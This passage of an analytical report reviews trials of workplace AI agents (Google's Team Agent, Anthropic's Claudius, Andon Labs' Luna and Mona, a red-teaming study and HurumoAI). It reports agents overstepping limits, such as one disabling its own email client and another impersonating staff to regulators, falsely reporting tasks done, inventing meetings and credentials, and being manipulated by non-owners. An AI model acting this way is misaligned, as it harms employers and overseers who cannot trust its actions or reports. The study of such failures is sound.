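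In the clearest success, a tech lead asked Team Agent for a good design document, and it found one that a colleague had posted a month earlier and that newer messages had since pushed out of view. The lead approved the proposal, which might otherwise never have had an answer. The task required little understanding of office life, since the agent only had to search a long record and a human could judge the result at once.

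In another success, the agent acted on its own initiative and found a fault in a way that one participant said no human would have tried. The paper doesn't give the severity of the fault or the number of false alarms that came with it, and the same participant complained that unasked work was polluting the team's documents. Bug trackers usually record whether a team accepts a report, fixes the problem or closes the report as mistaken, so Google could have counted the outcomes of every bug that Team Agent filed unasked and compared the time developers spent on the bad reports with the value of the good ones.

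The agent also helped manage group conversations. When a group chat dragged on, it suggested a meeting, which one participant appreciated. When two people monopolised a channel with 1,500 members, it nudged them into a side thread. This was worth a little awkwardness, because if even a third of the members spend five seconds looking at each new message, every message takes up about 40 minutes of the company's time.

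These interventions closely resemble the unwanted offers to mediate. In both, a few people are exchanging many messages, and Qadri and colleagues found that the agent handled countable features like message volume well but meaning badly. Message volume is nearly enough to judge when to step into a channel of 1,500 people, but a long exchange may be what a team's own chat is for. Separate settings for large and small channels would probably have prevented some of the failures with little effect on the successes.

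Some people wanted the agent to intervene more. One was glad when the agent sent a direct message saying that a piece of work had drifted from the team's plan. Another said that a good program manager calls people out, and wanted an agent that did the same.

### A tool, a teammate or an intern with nine bosses

Participants disagreed about what Team Agent was. One rejected the word "teammate", saying that teammates are human. One team gave the agent a name and female pronouns, and one member spoke of its "soul". Some people liked the friendly manner the developers had chosen and said it made them feel more connected. Others found it insincere. One said that a human personal assistant would not send encouraging emojis to maintain the boss's self-esteem, and several disliked praise from a machine.

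The disagreement mattered in practice because people also differed about who could give orders to whom. One participant compared the agent to an intern taking orders from nine teammates. Some colleagues disliked getting reminders from software, which another participant likened to being "babysat". Several settled the question by ranking the agent below themselves, as a "talkative intern" or a "failing apprentice".

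Feedback on tone divided participants the most, though their reactions were closer to shock than anger. The private message about the sarcastic joke "freaked" out the participant who described it. Another said that such feedback was a manager's job and should never come from an agent. A third, a manager, could imagine it being useful when the boss behaves badly in the chat and nobody dares to object.

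One team reacted very differently. An engineering lead told Team Agent in a team-wide channel to stop talking. The agent thanked the lead privately for the direct feedback and asked them to give it in private next time. The lead was impressed enough to share a screenshot, and a colleague concluded, "It has a feeling." A language model instructed to be a sociable teammate would be expected to write such a message, so it is not evidence of feelings, but it did influence people. The colleague thought the agent was encouraging good behaviour, although the behaviour it corrected this time was a user's attempt to make it stop.

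People who felt they had chosen the agent were more forgiving of it. One participant, whose team had a history of trying out AI on its own reports, compared it to a puppy, not yet trustworthy but full of potential. Another described it as "thrust upon us" and resented nearly everything it did unasked. Qadri and colleagues conclude that a sense of control makes people more tolerant of failures. That is plausible, but disliking an agent may also make people more likely to remember that nobody consulted them.

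### Quieter channels and missing help

According to Qadri and colleagues, Team Agent collected no more data than the company's email and chat systems already did. But unlike email, the agent could comment on what people wrote, even a joke. Several people felt watched once they saw that it was reading their messages and might object to them. One compared it to "big brother", and another felt a need to be "super positive all the time" to avoid complaints from it.

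Some participants moved conversations away from the agent. One had created a separate chat without agents to preserve a sense of autonomy, and another described moving sensitive discussions, such as hiring decisions, out of the agent's view. Kuse's staff did the same when they set up a Slack channel that Junior can't enter. If people take their candid conversations elsewhere, the agent loses information that would help it tell a joke from an insult, and colleagues who remain in the main channel no longer hear the discussion.

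The study doesn't show how far this went at Google. One participant speculated that the team was using its chat less, but the researchers did not check message counts. Many of the quoted complaints about the agent's manner and monitoring come from three participants (P2, P7 and P13). Their accounts are specific and believable, but they don't establish that most teams stopped talking. Logs from the weeks before and after the agent's arrival would show whether people sent fewer messages, especially if they could be compared with logs from teams that got the agent later.

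When Team Agent was the first to react to a problem posted in a team chat, colleagues assumed that someone was dealing with it and said nothing. One participant called this a "bystander effect", after the tendency of people in a crowd to leave an emergency to somebody else. "Really it's the agent and they're not helping me at all," the participant said. A fast but useless reply can therefore be worse than no reply, because a colleague would eventually have stepped in if the agent had not responded.

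An experiment at the University of California, Irvine, by Nixon and others suggests that an AI teammate can also disturb relations between people when nobody is asking for help. According to SmarterArticles' *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (2026), small groups of students had about 18 minutes to decide whether to send a rescue team after a stranded climber. In 16 of the 33 groups, one of the three members was an AI. It talked more than anyone else and contributed the least new information, while the two humans became less responsive to each other and reported a weaker sense of belonging. An 18-minute student exercise is very different from work in an established engineering team, and responding less to a fellow student is not the same as ignoring a request for help. But unlike the Google interviews, the experiment included groups without an AI for comparison.

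Google could test for the bystander effect by having the agent hold back its reply and its emoji for, say, 20 minutes in a random half of requests for help. If people answered sooner in that half and more of the problems got solved, the participant's suspicion would be right. If nobody answered during the delay, the agent would be filling a gap that existed before it joined the team.

### Autonomy that an agent has to earn

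Several participants suggested treating the agent like a new employee. One explained that a team gives a junior employee easy tasks and grants more power once the employee has done them well. Team Agent instead arrived with its full range of unrequested behaviour. "It hasn't earned its space, it has asserted its space," said the participant who had described it as thrust upon the team. In a central recommendation, Qadri and colleagues say the team should start with tight limits on what an agent does unasked and loosen them as it demonstrates competence.

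Some teams were already doing this on their own. One treated the agent like a new hire and gave it low-stakes tasks in the team's own chat, where colleagues could correct mistakes before anyone else saw them. Another kept it in what a member called "walled garden" situations. The participant who spoke of earned space suggested that the agent would naturally prove itself on explicit instructions before acting on its own initiative.

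Starting small makes sense because early mistakes can damage trust. One participant learned not to trust Team Agent and soon began to ignore it, so even a correct warning would have had no effect. In *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, participants followed an agent's behaviour over a simulated week. Their trust fell when the agent repeatedly did more or less than they wanted, and it did not necessarily recover when the agent behaved well again. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) found that users were significantly less willing to grant an agent permissions after it had made a mistake.

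Users of coding agents seem to give them more autonomy as they gain experience. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Anthropic's Claude Code let it work without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and the share rises to more than 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Growing trust explains only part of this rise, because the product improved over the same period and users gave it more ambitious tasks. People who never came to trust it may also have stopped using it. Programmers can also run tests on an agent's code, but no such test can show whether an AI teammate's comment will annoy the team.

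The apprenticeship model is difficult to copy because Team Agent's abilities were so uneven. When a junior engineer can track down a difficult bug, colleagues reasonably assume that the same person knows not to tag a vice president in it. One participant observed that an agent can be great at debugging and still get all the social norms wrong, a combination that is rare in a human. Teams can therefore learn less about an agent from its success on easy tasks than they could about a person.

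*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes a related problem: a system can be very good on average and still hard to use if people can't tell where it is reliable. Imagine an agent that does 100 tasks and gets 80 right. It makes 4 of its 20 mistakes on 70 tasks of one kind, and the other 16 on 30 tasks of another kind. A team that can tell the two kinds apart can check the 30 and accept 4 mistakes in the rest. A team that can't must either check all 100, more than three times as many, or accept 20 mistakes. The participant who felt obliged to watch Team Agent's "every action" was in roughly the second team's position.

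*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) distinguishes between a tool whose strengths match what users expect and one whose strengths they can see clearly. Team Agent was neither, because its mix of skills was surprising and its workings were obscure. One participant told it to stop responding so much and it agreed, but the participant had no idea where in its memory the change had been stored, if anywhere. A team in that position can't tell whether it has corrected the fault.

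One response to uneven ability is to grant autonomy one skill at a time. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) sets out a scheme in which an agent starts by only observing. It moves up a level of autonomy in a skill when there is evidence of competence and a human authorises the change, and it drops back automatically if quality declines. Under these rules, Team Agent might soon have been allowed to retrieve old documents without being asked, but would still have needed a request before creating new ones or commenting on anyone's tone.

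The scheme depends on how narrowly the skills are defined. "Managing conversations" would be too broad, because the agent was good at moving a long thread out of a huge channel but bad at interpreting a debate. Testing many narrow skills takes a long time. As with Ivy's escalations, ruling out a success rate below 95% takes 59 correct results in a row for each skill. Testing 20 skills would take 1,180 results, so at five responses a day a single team would need almost a year, even if the agent never made a mistake.

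Twenty teams that pooled their results could finish in about two and a half weeks. Pooling would work for finding documents, which is much the same job everywhere, but not for judging jokes, since one team's normal banter might offend another. Software companies can pool far more evidence. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* explains that on several plans users no longer have to approve actions one by one unless they change the setting, because the automatic mode did at least as well as manual review on every measure the company tested. The agent therefore starts with this freedom because of the vendor's tests, not its record with each user. That may be reasonable for common programming tasks, but a vendor can't find out in advance which of a particular team's old documents still apply. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) accepts gradual increases in freedom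 within a fixed limit, but objects to raising that limit in response to good performance.

An apprentice also needs colleagues who are willing to teach. One participant said that people take the time to explain when a junior team member needs help, but when the agent needs help, they ask why it isn't bringing any value.

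## Months-long trials with money at stake: Claudius and Luna

An agent that runs a shop does much of the work of a junior office job, such as answering messages, ordering supplies, keeping records, screening applicants and drawing up a rota. Two agents, Claudius and Luna, have done this for months. They had email, chat, a budget and a target, and they dealt with people who haggled with them, ignored them or turned up late. Theirs is the longest public record of agents in that position. The shops' accounts also provide a measure of results, which the Google interviews with Team Agent's users lacked.

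Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up, built the systems behind both agents. *Andon Labs*, the company's profile on the website of its investor Y Combinator, lists eight staff and gives the company's purpose as "Autonomous organizations without humans in the loop". In September 2026 the company began offering outsiders Pion, the platform that runs its own businesses, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). It therefore gains both from publishing striking failures, which draw attention to its research, and from persuading people that an agent can run a firm.

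### A fridge in Anthropic's lunchroom

In the first phase of Project Vend, in early 2025, the shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic has since replaced several times. Its instructions made it responsible for stock, prices and avoiding bankruptcy, and allowed it to sell more than ordinary snacks. It could search the web, talk to customers in Slack and change prices at the checkout. It also kept notes on balances and cash flow, because the shop's full history would not fit in its context window.

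Claudius sold to real customers, but its supply side was partly staged. Its email tool could not send real emails, and Andon Labs, whose staff restocked the fridge, acted as the wholesaler without revealing this to Claudius.

Claudius was good at finding suppliers. When somebody asked for Chocomel, a Dutch chocolate milk, it quickly found two sellers of Dutch products. It also offered pre-orders after an employee suggested them, and it refused requests for dangerous items. But it lost money, and Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run a vending business.

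Most of the losses came from Claudius agreeing with whoever was writing to it. One employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others wanted one too, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. The shop's value fell most steeply after Claudius made a large purchase of metal cubes, which it then sold at a loss. Customers talked it into issuing discount codes, then used those codes to argue down prices it had already quoted to others. It also gave some goods away, including a bag of crisps and a cube.

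Claudius offered Anthropic employees a 25% discount, although they made up about 99% of its customers, so the discount amounted to a general price cut. If a shop buys a drink for $2 and sells it for $2.50, 25% off brings the price to $1.88 and the shop loses 12 cents on each sale. When an employee pointed out the problem, Claudius called it an excellent point and announced that it would abolish the discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. An agent can agree to a new policy in one conversation and still treat the next customer as before if the policy isn't added to the notes or instructions it reads each time.

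Eagerness to please doesn't explain all of Claudius's mistakes. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius replied only that it would bear the request in mind. It kept charging $3 for Coke Zero even after a customer pointed out that the staff fridge next to it had the same drink for free. For a time it also told customers to send payments to a Venmo account that did not exist, an error similar to telling an employee the wrong leave balance.

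### Sarah, the blue blazer and the invented meeting

On the afternoon of 31 March 2025, Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with Sarah from Andon Labs, but no such person existed. When a real Andon Labs employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight it claimed to have visited 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address in the cartoon, to sign a contract in person. The next morning it promised to deliver goods itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic staff replied that a language model can't wear clothes, and Claudius tried to send several emails to Anthropic's security team.

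It was April Fool's Day, and Claudius eventually used the date to explain what had happened. Its notes described a meeting, which never took place, where security staff said that somebody had modified Claudius to believe it was a person, as a joke. Claudius gave this explanation to its puzzled customers and then resumed its normal work selling snacks.

Anthropic does not know what started the episode or what ended it. The set-up included some deceptions, such as Claudius being told in its instructions that it was using email when it was using Slack, but nobody has shown that these caused the episode. One episode is also too few to estimate how often this happens.

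For an employer, the invented meeting is more worrying than the claim about the blazer, which everyone in the office could see was false. A note of a meeting that never happened looks like any other note, and the agent may later act on it. A company could catch some false notes by regularly checking the agent's notes against the message logs.

### Cost prices, checklists and an AI chief executive

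Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) describes a second phase with newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. Claudius got a customer database, a web browser for comparing suppliers, a tool for setting reminders, and payment links to collect money before placing an order. Its inventory system now always showed what it had paid for each item. Claudius still could not pay suppliers, so a human had to see every purchase first.

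Anthropic added two more agents. Clothius designed T-shirts, hats and other branded goods, many of which made a decent profit. Seymour Cash, which acted as chief executive, set Claudius targets such as selling 100 items in a week and received its reports in a Slack channel for agents. The business grew to three cities, with two machines in San Francisco and one each in New York and London.

Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared as the second phase went on, although the shop still could not reliably make a profit on its most popular items. Anthropic quotes a message in which Cash compared revenue with two targets. Claudius had taken $408.75, apparently that day, which was 208% of the short-term target. For the third quarter it had reached $2,649.20, or 17.7% of the $15,000 goal. The message doesn't show how much of the quarter was left, so it can't establish how close Claudius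 finished to the quarterly goal. Cash also made a small arithmetic error, giving the remaining gap as $12,287.25, which is $63.55 too low.

Profit at this scale also depends on free labour. Anthropic says the agents needed a great deal of human support, both to stack shelves and to get out of awkward situations with customers. At a 50% margin, the minimum Cash required, $2,649 in sales leaves about $1,325. If human help cost $30 an hour, 44 hours would use up almost all of that.

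Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half under Cash, the new chief executive, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. A refund on a $20 item costs the shop as much revenue as four 25% discounts on the same item, so some of the generosity had moved to a more expensive form. Cash turned down more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to be lenient with customers but approved roughly 89% of them. Anthropic concedes that the shop may have made money in spite of Cash. Until Anthropic tightened their instructions, the two agents spent some nights exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning.

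Anthropic says procedures were among the most effective changes. When a customer asked for a new product, Claudius now had to research the price and delivery time before answering. It then quoted higher prices and later delivery dates, which were more realistic.

Claudius had sold cubes at a loss because it quoted a price without looking up the cost. A target of avoiding losses does not give the model that cost, but the checklist's research step does, just before the model writes the quote. Cash was also a poor reviewer because it ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and tended to find the same requests reasonable. Clothius did better, probably because it had a separate job.

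Anthropic notes that its staff had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals, which may explain some of the improvement. This would have reduced discounts under any chief executive.

### What staff could still talk Claudius into

Claudius set better prices but was still almost as easy to fool. A product engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Cash called the idea "brilliant" and drafted terms for 400 pounds at 65 cents. The shop and the engineer would settle the difference if the market price moved. This was a futures contract, which the US Onion Futures Act of 1958 bans for onions. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them about the law.

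When someone reported thefts from the fridge, Claudius proposed messaging the unknown thieves to demand payment. It then offered the person who reported the thefts a job as security officer at $10 an hour. The wage was well below California's minimum, and Claudius had no authority to hire. During a vote on a name for the chief executive, an employee claimed, without evidence, that an entire part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", which a colleague named Mihir had suggested. Claudius accepted the claim and, after further persuasion, announced that Mihir himself was now chief executive. The people running the project had to reverse the appointment.

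Other employees tried to buy gold bars below the market price, and some got Claudius to end every message with a chosen emoji. These employees were looking for weaknesses, but the false vote still matters for offices, where people often say a manager has approved something. Claudius had no rule for checking such a claim, and a polite message from a plausible person was enough for Claudius to accept it. Anthropic later handed the shop to a newsroom for a harsher test of the same weakness.

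### A shop on Union Street

Luna had more freedom than Claudius. Andon Labs leased a shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district for three years and left Luna to turn it into a profitable business, with $100,000, a company credit card and internet access. Blooloop's *Andon Market* quotes the company as saying Luna could "do whatever it wanted with it". The shop, Andon Market, opened on 1 April 2026. Luna chose the stock, mostly books, candles, games and prints, and set the prices and opening hours. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna works through email, a phone line, the card and security camera images.

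Luna also hired people. It advertised on Indeed, interviewed applicants by phone and offered some of them work after a single call of 5 to 15 minutes. It rejected computer science students who had applied out of curiosity, because they had no retail experience. It did not always say that it was an AI unless somebody asked. Luna explained that this was "not something I'd lead with in a job listing", since it might put off good applicants before they had read about the role. daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, a summary of Andon Labs' launch post, presents this as one of the behaviour problems the trial revealed. Some of Luna's applicants did not know that an AI was interviewing them, whereas everyone at Asanify knew from the first day that Ivy was an AI.

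Luna handled routine administration unevenly. The day after the store opened, it lost the staff rota and emailed every employee to ask whether anyone could come in. It ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put the surplus 999 on sale. It tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan for the shopfront, apparently after a mistake in a location menu. It also wrote a rule about phones after seeing a worker on camera. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in the organisation's register of AI incidents, lists Luna's false statements and its monitoring of staff as harms that had already occurred.

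Accounts differ on how much Luna did without help. In *On Running a Real Business*, a post under its own name, Luna wrote that in one week it had ordered tinned seafood and greeting cards, agreed deals with artists and changed employees' schedules, all without prior human approval. It consulted "the Board", meaning the people at Andon Labs, when a checkout tool broke. The post was a reply to someone who had asked for logs separating human decisions from the agent's. A language model's account of its own week is a weak substitute for such logs, particularly when the agent has a record of false statements. The Next Web claims the opposite, that every important decision followed a human prompt. That is an overstatement if it includes the stock and the hiring, but it fairly describes Luna's best-known decision.

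### Seventeen late arrivals in 23 shifts

Luna wrote an employee handbook six days before it hired anyone. According to TechFeed's Japanese digest of an article in The Decoder, employees would get a formal warning after three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days and be dismissed if the lateness continued. The handbook then dropped out of Luna's working memory. Andon Labs has not explained exactly how, but an agent doesn't notice that a document is missing if nothing prompts it to reread it.

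One employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. At that rate, the third late arrival would be expected at about the fourth shift, so the rule requiring a warning for three in a month should have applied almost at once. Luna formally recorded only six of the 17, which was still twice the number that required a warning if they all fell within the same month. The 11 it let pass may include the morning when the employee, alone on shift, opened the shop 68 minutes late. Other staff said Luna had told them not to worry too much about lateness, according to 凤凰网's *全球首例* (2026), a Chinese account of a TIME article.

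*That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) describes other problems with the same employee. Luna approved and then refused a request to buy snacks on the company card, and the employee bought them anyway. Another time, the employee announced a trip to a shop, and Luna wrote "STOP" because nobody else was there to watch the store.

The dismissal came in July, and Andon Labs made it public in mid-August. The process began when someone at the company asked Luna to search its memory for the handbook and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna found the rules, recognised the pattern and recommended a formal warning. After the staff member told it that people at Andon Labs had already spoken to the employee formally and in person several times, without effect, Luna recommended dismissal. Humans reviewed the decision and carried it out, since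 Luna had advised that a conversation would be the best way to break the news. Andon Labs was the worker's formal employer throughout.

The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) quotes the company's claim that, to its knowledge, this was the first time an AI boss had fired a human. Pirate Wires (2026) quotes the company as also writing that "Luna needed a nudge from us". The nudge matters because Luna's change of mind can be read in two very different ways.

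On one reading, Luna applied its handbook correctly both times. The next step was a warning if nobody had formally given one, and dismissal once Luna was told that formal talks had failed. Luna then lacked information at first, because the conversations had taken place in person and weren't recorded in its systems. On another reading, Luna went along with the person writing to it, as Claudius had done with discounts. A manager who asks a subordinate whether someone is "still a good fit" hints at the answer, and hints more strongly by sending a second message that removes the case for leniency.

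One dismissal can't show whether Luna's recommendation depended on the handbook or the human's message. Andon Labs could test this by giving the same agent the same records a hundred times and changing only the message. Some messages would be neutral, and others would suggest that the employee deserved another chance. If Luna recommended dismissal in nearly all the runs, its decision was based on the handbook. If the recommendation followed the hint, a manager could use the agent to make a personal wish look like an impartial ruling.

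The accounts also differ on earlier warnings. The Next Web reports that Luna itself had issued escalating warnings and arranged extra training over several months. This is hard to reconcile with Luna proposing a first formal warning in July, unless the earlier warnings were informal or Luna had lost track of those as well.

Lukas Petersson, co-founder of Andon Labs, said that a human boss would probably have fired the employee much sooner. He may be right, but the delay served neither the other staff nor the employee well. The staff had to cope with a colleague who left the shop closed, and the employee was treated leniently for months and then dismissed, when a warning in the first fortnight might have saved the job. A simple program would have avoided both problems by comparing arrival times with the rota and sending an alert at the third late arrival, so that Luna had to judge only how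 to respond.

Luna was then too quick to fill the vacancy. It recommended a candidate who had missed the first interview and may have lacked the qualifications.

### Losing money, with a decent manager

The store had $61,186 of its $100,000 left after five months, a fall of about $7,760 a month. Some of that money paid for fitting out the shop and for stock it has yet to sell, so the monthly loss from trading is probably smaller. Petersson says the losses may come from a combination of lenient management and poor business judgement. Poor judgement seems more important. When an SFGate reporter visited in September, the balance was about $60,000, too rough a figure to show whether the losses had slowed. Revenue was far below the cost of running the model. About an hour into a shift, a clerk told IEEE Spectrum that two customers had come in and neither had bought anything, so opening 68 minutes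 late on a day like that would lose very few sales.

Customers order by picking up a telephone and talking to Luna. When the SFGate reporter asked for an Olipop, a brand of soda, Luna answered that the shop did not sell lollipops. In June two members of the psychiatry department at a Boston hospital tried to buy mugs while Luna was offline, but the clerk was not authorised to take payment in any form. The two customers spent about two weeks emailing Luna about broken payment links and contradictory instructions, and the mugs arrived in pieces. The operators had removed the obvious fallback, since the clerk had the mugs at the counter and needed only permission to complete the sale.

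Luna's small staff have very different opinions of it as a boss. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that workers found the experience "nauseating and disgusting". One employee told Pirate Wires that working under "a damn near non-entity" was the easiest job they had ever had, and worried more about the shop's failure to make money. The clerk who spoke to IEEE Spectrum called Luna a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility about time off, but sometimes ignores its instructions to check something in the back, to avoid leaving the shop floor unattended. Luna also keeps mistaking an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asking for it to be removed.

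"It's almost like I'm running the store", the clerk said, "and then there's an AI that has a checklist." If so, the shop's results are partly the work of an employee who knows which of Luna's orders to disregard. With a less sensible clerk, sales might have been lower, and the lower figure would have counted against Luna.

### Eggs in Stockholm

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April with Mona, an agent that runs on Google's Gemini. Human baristas make the coffee. *Would you take orders from a chatbot?* (Farrant, 2026) describes how Mona handles nearly everything else, from hiring to ordering supplies. When the café needed a barista, Mona advertised the job, screened CVs, interviewed applicants by phone and made the offers without human help, according to Fortune (2026).

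In its first week of ordering, Mona bought 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the baristas objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. Because fresh tomatoes were spoiling, it ordered 22.5 kilograms of tinned ones for fresh sandwiches. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs on the "Hall of Shame", a shelf where the baristas display such purchases to customers.

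Mona also impersonated two employees in emails to the city's regulators, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. This failure gets less attention than the eggs, which cost a few dollars, but it is more serious because the employees could have to answer for statements they never made.

The "boom" was 44,000 Swedish kronor in two weeks, about $330 a day. In May The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported total sales of more than $5,700, with less than $5,000 left from a budget of over $21,000. Much of the money had gone on one-off set-up costs, so the early figures are weak evidence of whether the café can support itself.

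Mona and Luna both bought large quantities of things their staff couldn't use. They run on models from different companies, so the fault is less likely to lie in one company's model. The surrounding software could still be the cause, because the same eight-person firm set up both businesses.

### Which failures receded, and why that is hard to explain

The second Claudius sold below cost much less often than the first, discounts fell, and loss-making weeks largely ended. Anthropic's account of the second phase includes no further cases of Claudius claiming to be human. Even with new models and tools, Claudius still tended to believe what people told it, as the onion contract and the false election showed. Memory failures also continued. Discount codes came back within days in 2025, and Luna lost the rota and handbook in 2026.

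The problems that shrank were mostly ones where the operators could put the right fact in front of the model when it needed it, such as the purchase price beside the selling price. Those that persisted usually required the agent to notice that something was missing. Luna could apply its attendance rule within a single conversation once somebody told it to look, after months without looking. Ivy behaved in much the same way when it recorded that a query needed a follow-up and then left it for days. If this pattern is right, reminders and automatic checks would help an office agent more than a cleverer model would, but the trials can't confirm it, because too much changed at once:

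| | Claudius, phase one | Claudius, phase two | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (The Next Web) or Opus 4.8 (TechFeed) |
| Colleagues | Humans who restocked the fridge | The same, plus two other agents | Two or three shop workers |
| Customers | Anthropic staff, keen to test it | Anthropic staff, gradually losing interest | The public |
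| Spending | Through Andon Labs | A human saw each purchase | Its own company card |
| Result | Lost money | Few loss-making weeks later on | About $40,000 down by September |

Luna had to pick a line of business, attract strangers and manage employees, whereas Claudius had a captive market a few steps from its fridge, so the last row doesn't show that the newer model is a worse shopkeeper. The improvement between the two phases of Project Vend is just as hard to attribute to a single cause. Anthropic kept adjusting the set-up, without a clean break between phases, and the discounts fell while the instructions were changing and the customers were getting bored.

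Anthropic could have separated some of these causes in Project Vend, which had four machines in three cities. It could have tested each combination of old or new model with old or new tools on a separate machine, then moved each combination to a different machine every week so that no location favoured any of them. After a few months, comparing profits would have shown whether the better model or the visible cost price did more to stop the agent selling tungsten at a loss.

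## Stress trials by researchers and journalists

Anthropic's employees bought snacks from Claudius and also looked for its weaknesses. Other people have given agents wide access to find out what would go wrong. A group of researchers set up six agents and invited colleagues to try to break them, the journalist Evan Ratliff staffed a start-up with agents, and the mathematician Hannah Fry gave an agent a payment card. None of these agents worked for an ordinary company with customers to protect, so their operators could grant permissions that a cautious company would refuse.

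### Six agents and twenty researchers

In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues describe six agents they ran in February 2026. Each had an email account, files, persistent memory, a command line and access to Discord, a group chat service. Four used Kimi K2.5, a model whose weights anyone can download, and two used Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic has since replaced. All six used OpenClaw, the framework behind Junior, and ran on isolated virtual machines that kept them away from anyone's personal files.

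Each agent had one owner, who set it up and could change its permissions. The agents could run any command, in some cases with administrator rights, and could rewrite their own instructions. OpenClaw's developers advise against sharing an agent among several people and, above all, against letting untrusted people into its chat channels. Shapira and colleagues did not follow this advice, so their results don't show how the software performs when used as recommended. But an agent in an entry-level job can hardly avoid messages from people who don't own it. Kuse ran into the same weakness when it first connected OpenClaw to its company data.

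Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks looking for weaknesses in AI agents and found at least ten significant security breaches. In the eleven published case studies, agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, disclosed sensitive information, accepted false identities and ran destructive commands. Some used up computing resources without limit, and some passed unsafe practices on to other agents.

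In one case, an agent named Ash disabled its own email client to protect a secret that an outsider had entrusted to it. Ash had no tool for deleting a single message, but its unrestricted command-line access let it disable the whole client. It asked the outsider for confirmation twice. A rule requiring approval before any irreversible action would not have helped unless it also specified who could give that approval.

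Agents also reported tasks as complete when they weren't. For example, an agent could report that it had deleted confidential information that was still accessible. This is worse for an employer than a visible failure, because nobody looks for the problem.

Shapira and colleagues list five further cases in which the agents resisted. They identified a broadcast message as a policy violation, declined to help forge email, refused to tamper with data directly, rejected an attempt at manipulation, and coordinated with each other over suspicious requests. These five cases and the eleven failures can't be used to calculate how often attacks succeed, because the researchers chose the eleven to illustrate different kinds of failure and reported only some of the unsuccessful attacks.

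### Passive in ordinary work

The same agents showed little initiative when nobody was attacking them. Even when their owners told them to act autonomously, they usually asked for detailed instructions. They often got stuck during set-up, and the researchers had to install software for them by hand. One agent worked out how to set up an email service over several hours, finding a provider and correcting its own wrong assumptions. Shapira and colleagues describe this as an exception.

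A simple instruction to check email and respond when appropriate took several days to get right. At first the agent kept answering the same messages because nobody had told it when to stop. The owner asked it to devise its own way of tracking replies, and finally restricted it to unread messages. Scheduled tasks also failed frequently until a software upgrade on 10 February, and a human often had to notice and restart them.

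Reuth Mirsky, one of the researchers, has proposed a scale of autonomy from level 0 to level 5. An agent at level 2 can carry out well-defined parts of a task on its own. An agent at level 3 can also recognise when a situation exceeds its competence and hand it to a human. The researchers place their agents at level 2. This level is awkward for a junior job, because an agent that can't recognise its limits will hand over only the cases that somebody foresaw.

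### HurumoAI, a start-up with one human

Ratliff's HurumoAI has run for much longer, and its agents mostly dealt with people who wished them well. Ratliff began building it in June 2025 with Maty Bohacek, a Stanford student who does AI research, and told the story in the podcast *Shell Game*. In Scientific American's *What happens when you let AI agents run an entire start-up*, Ratliff describes a staff of five agents, two of them co-founders, that could use email, Slack, telephone and video.

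The agents' main product is Sloth Surf, a web service for procrastinators. A user who is about to watch videos enters the topic, and an agent looks at the videos instead and emails a summary. The agents chose the name and wrote all of the code, as Ratliff explained in Clearer Thinking's *What happens when your co-workers are AIs?* (2026). Thousands of people have used the service, although some of them presumably came from the podcast's audience. By the spring of 2026 HurumoAI had raised no money, although its chief executive, an agent named Kyle Law, had pitched to investors.

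Kyle was more successful on LinkedIn, where it posted advice about start-up life and gained over 300 connections. LinkedIn's marketing department invited Kyle to speak to more than 500 employees by video, and the company banned it the next day. LinkedIn's terms exclude automated users, and the company had already removed the other agents' profiles.

Ratliff's greatest difficulty was that the agents made things up. They would phone unprompted to report work they had never done. Ratliff told Scientific American that about 10% of what they said was "just completely made-up", an offhand estimate. At that rate, if false reports occur independently, a manager who receives ten reports a day would find all ten true on only about 35% of days (0.9¹⁰). Since true and false reports sound alike, the manager has to check all of them.

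The agents' memory could make a fabrication permanent. Kyle's memory is a document that records every event since Kyle was created, and by February it had grown to about 300 pages. Ratliff had given Kyle only the basic role of someone thinking about co-founding a start-up. When Ratliff asked about its past, Kyle claimed to have attended Stanford and worked at two earlier start-ups. The claim went into the document, Kyle read it before later conversations, and each retelling added another entry. A made-up progress report could persist in the same way.

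HurumoAI also hired a human intern, Julia. An AI video avatar interviewed the candidates, who all knew they would be working with agents. According to Ratliff, the agents' supervision of Julia "went poorly". They would ask her to do something and later have no memory of it, and they had trouble checking whether her work was good enough.

The agents needed a good deal of direction. Ratliff, the only human in the company, decided that they should build a product around AI agents, assigned their roles and told them to set up their LinkedIn profiles. Ratliff says the agents ran the company day to day, but also says managing them meant telling them what to do all day and having them redo what they got wrong. Without a count of those instructions, it is impossible to say how much of the company's output depended on Ratliff.

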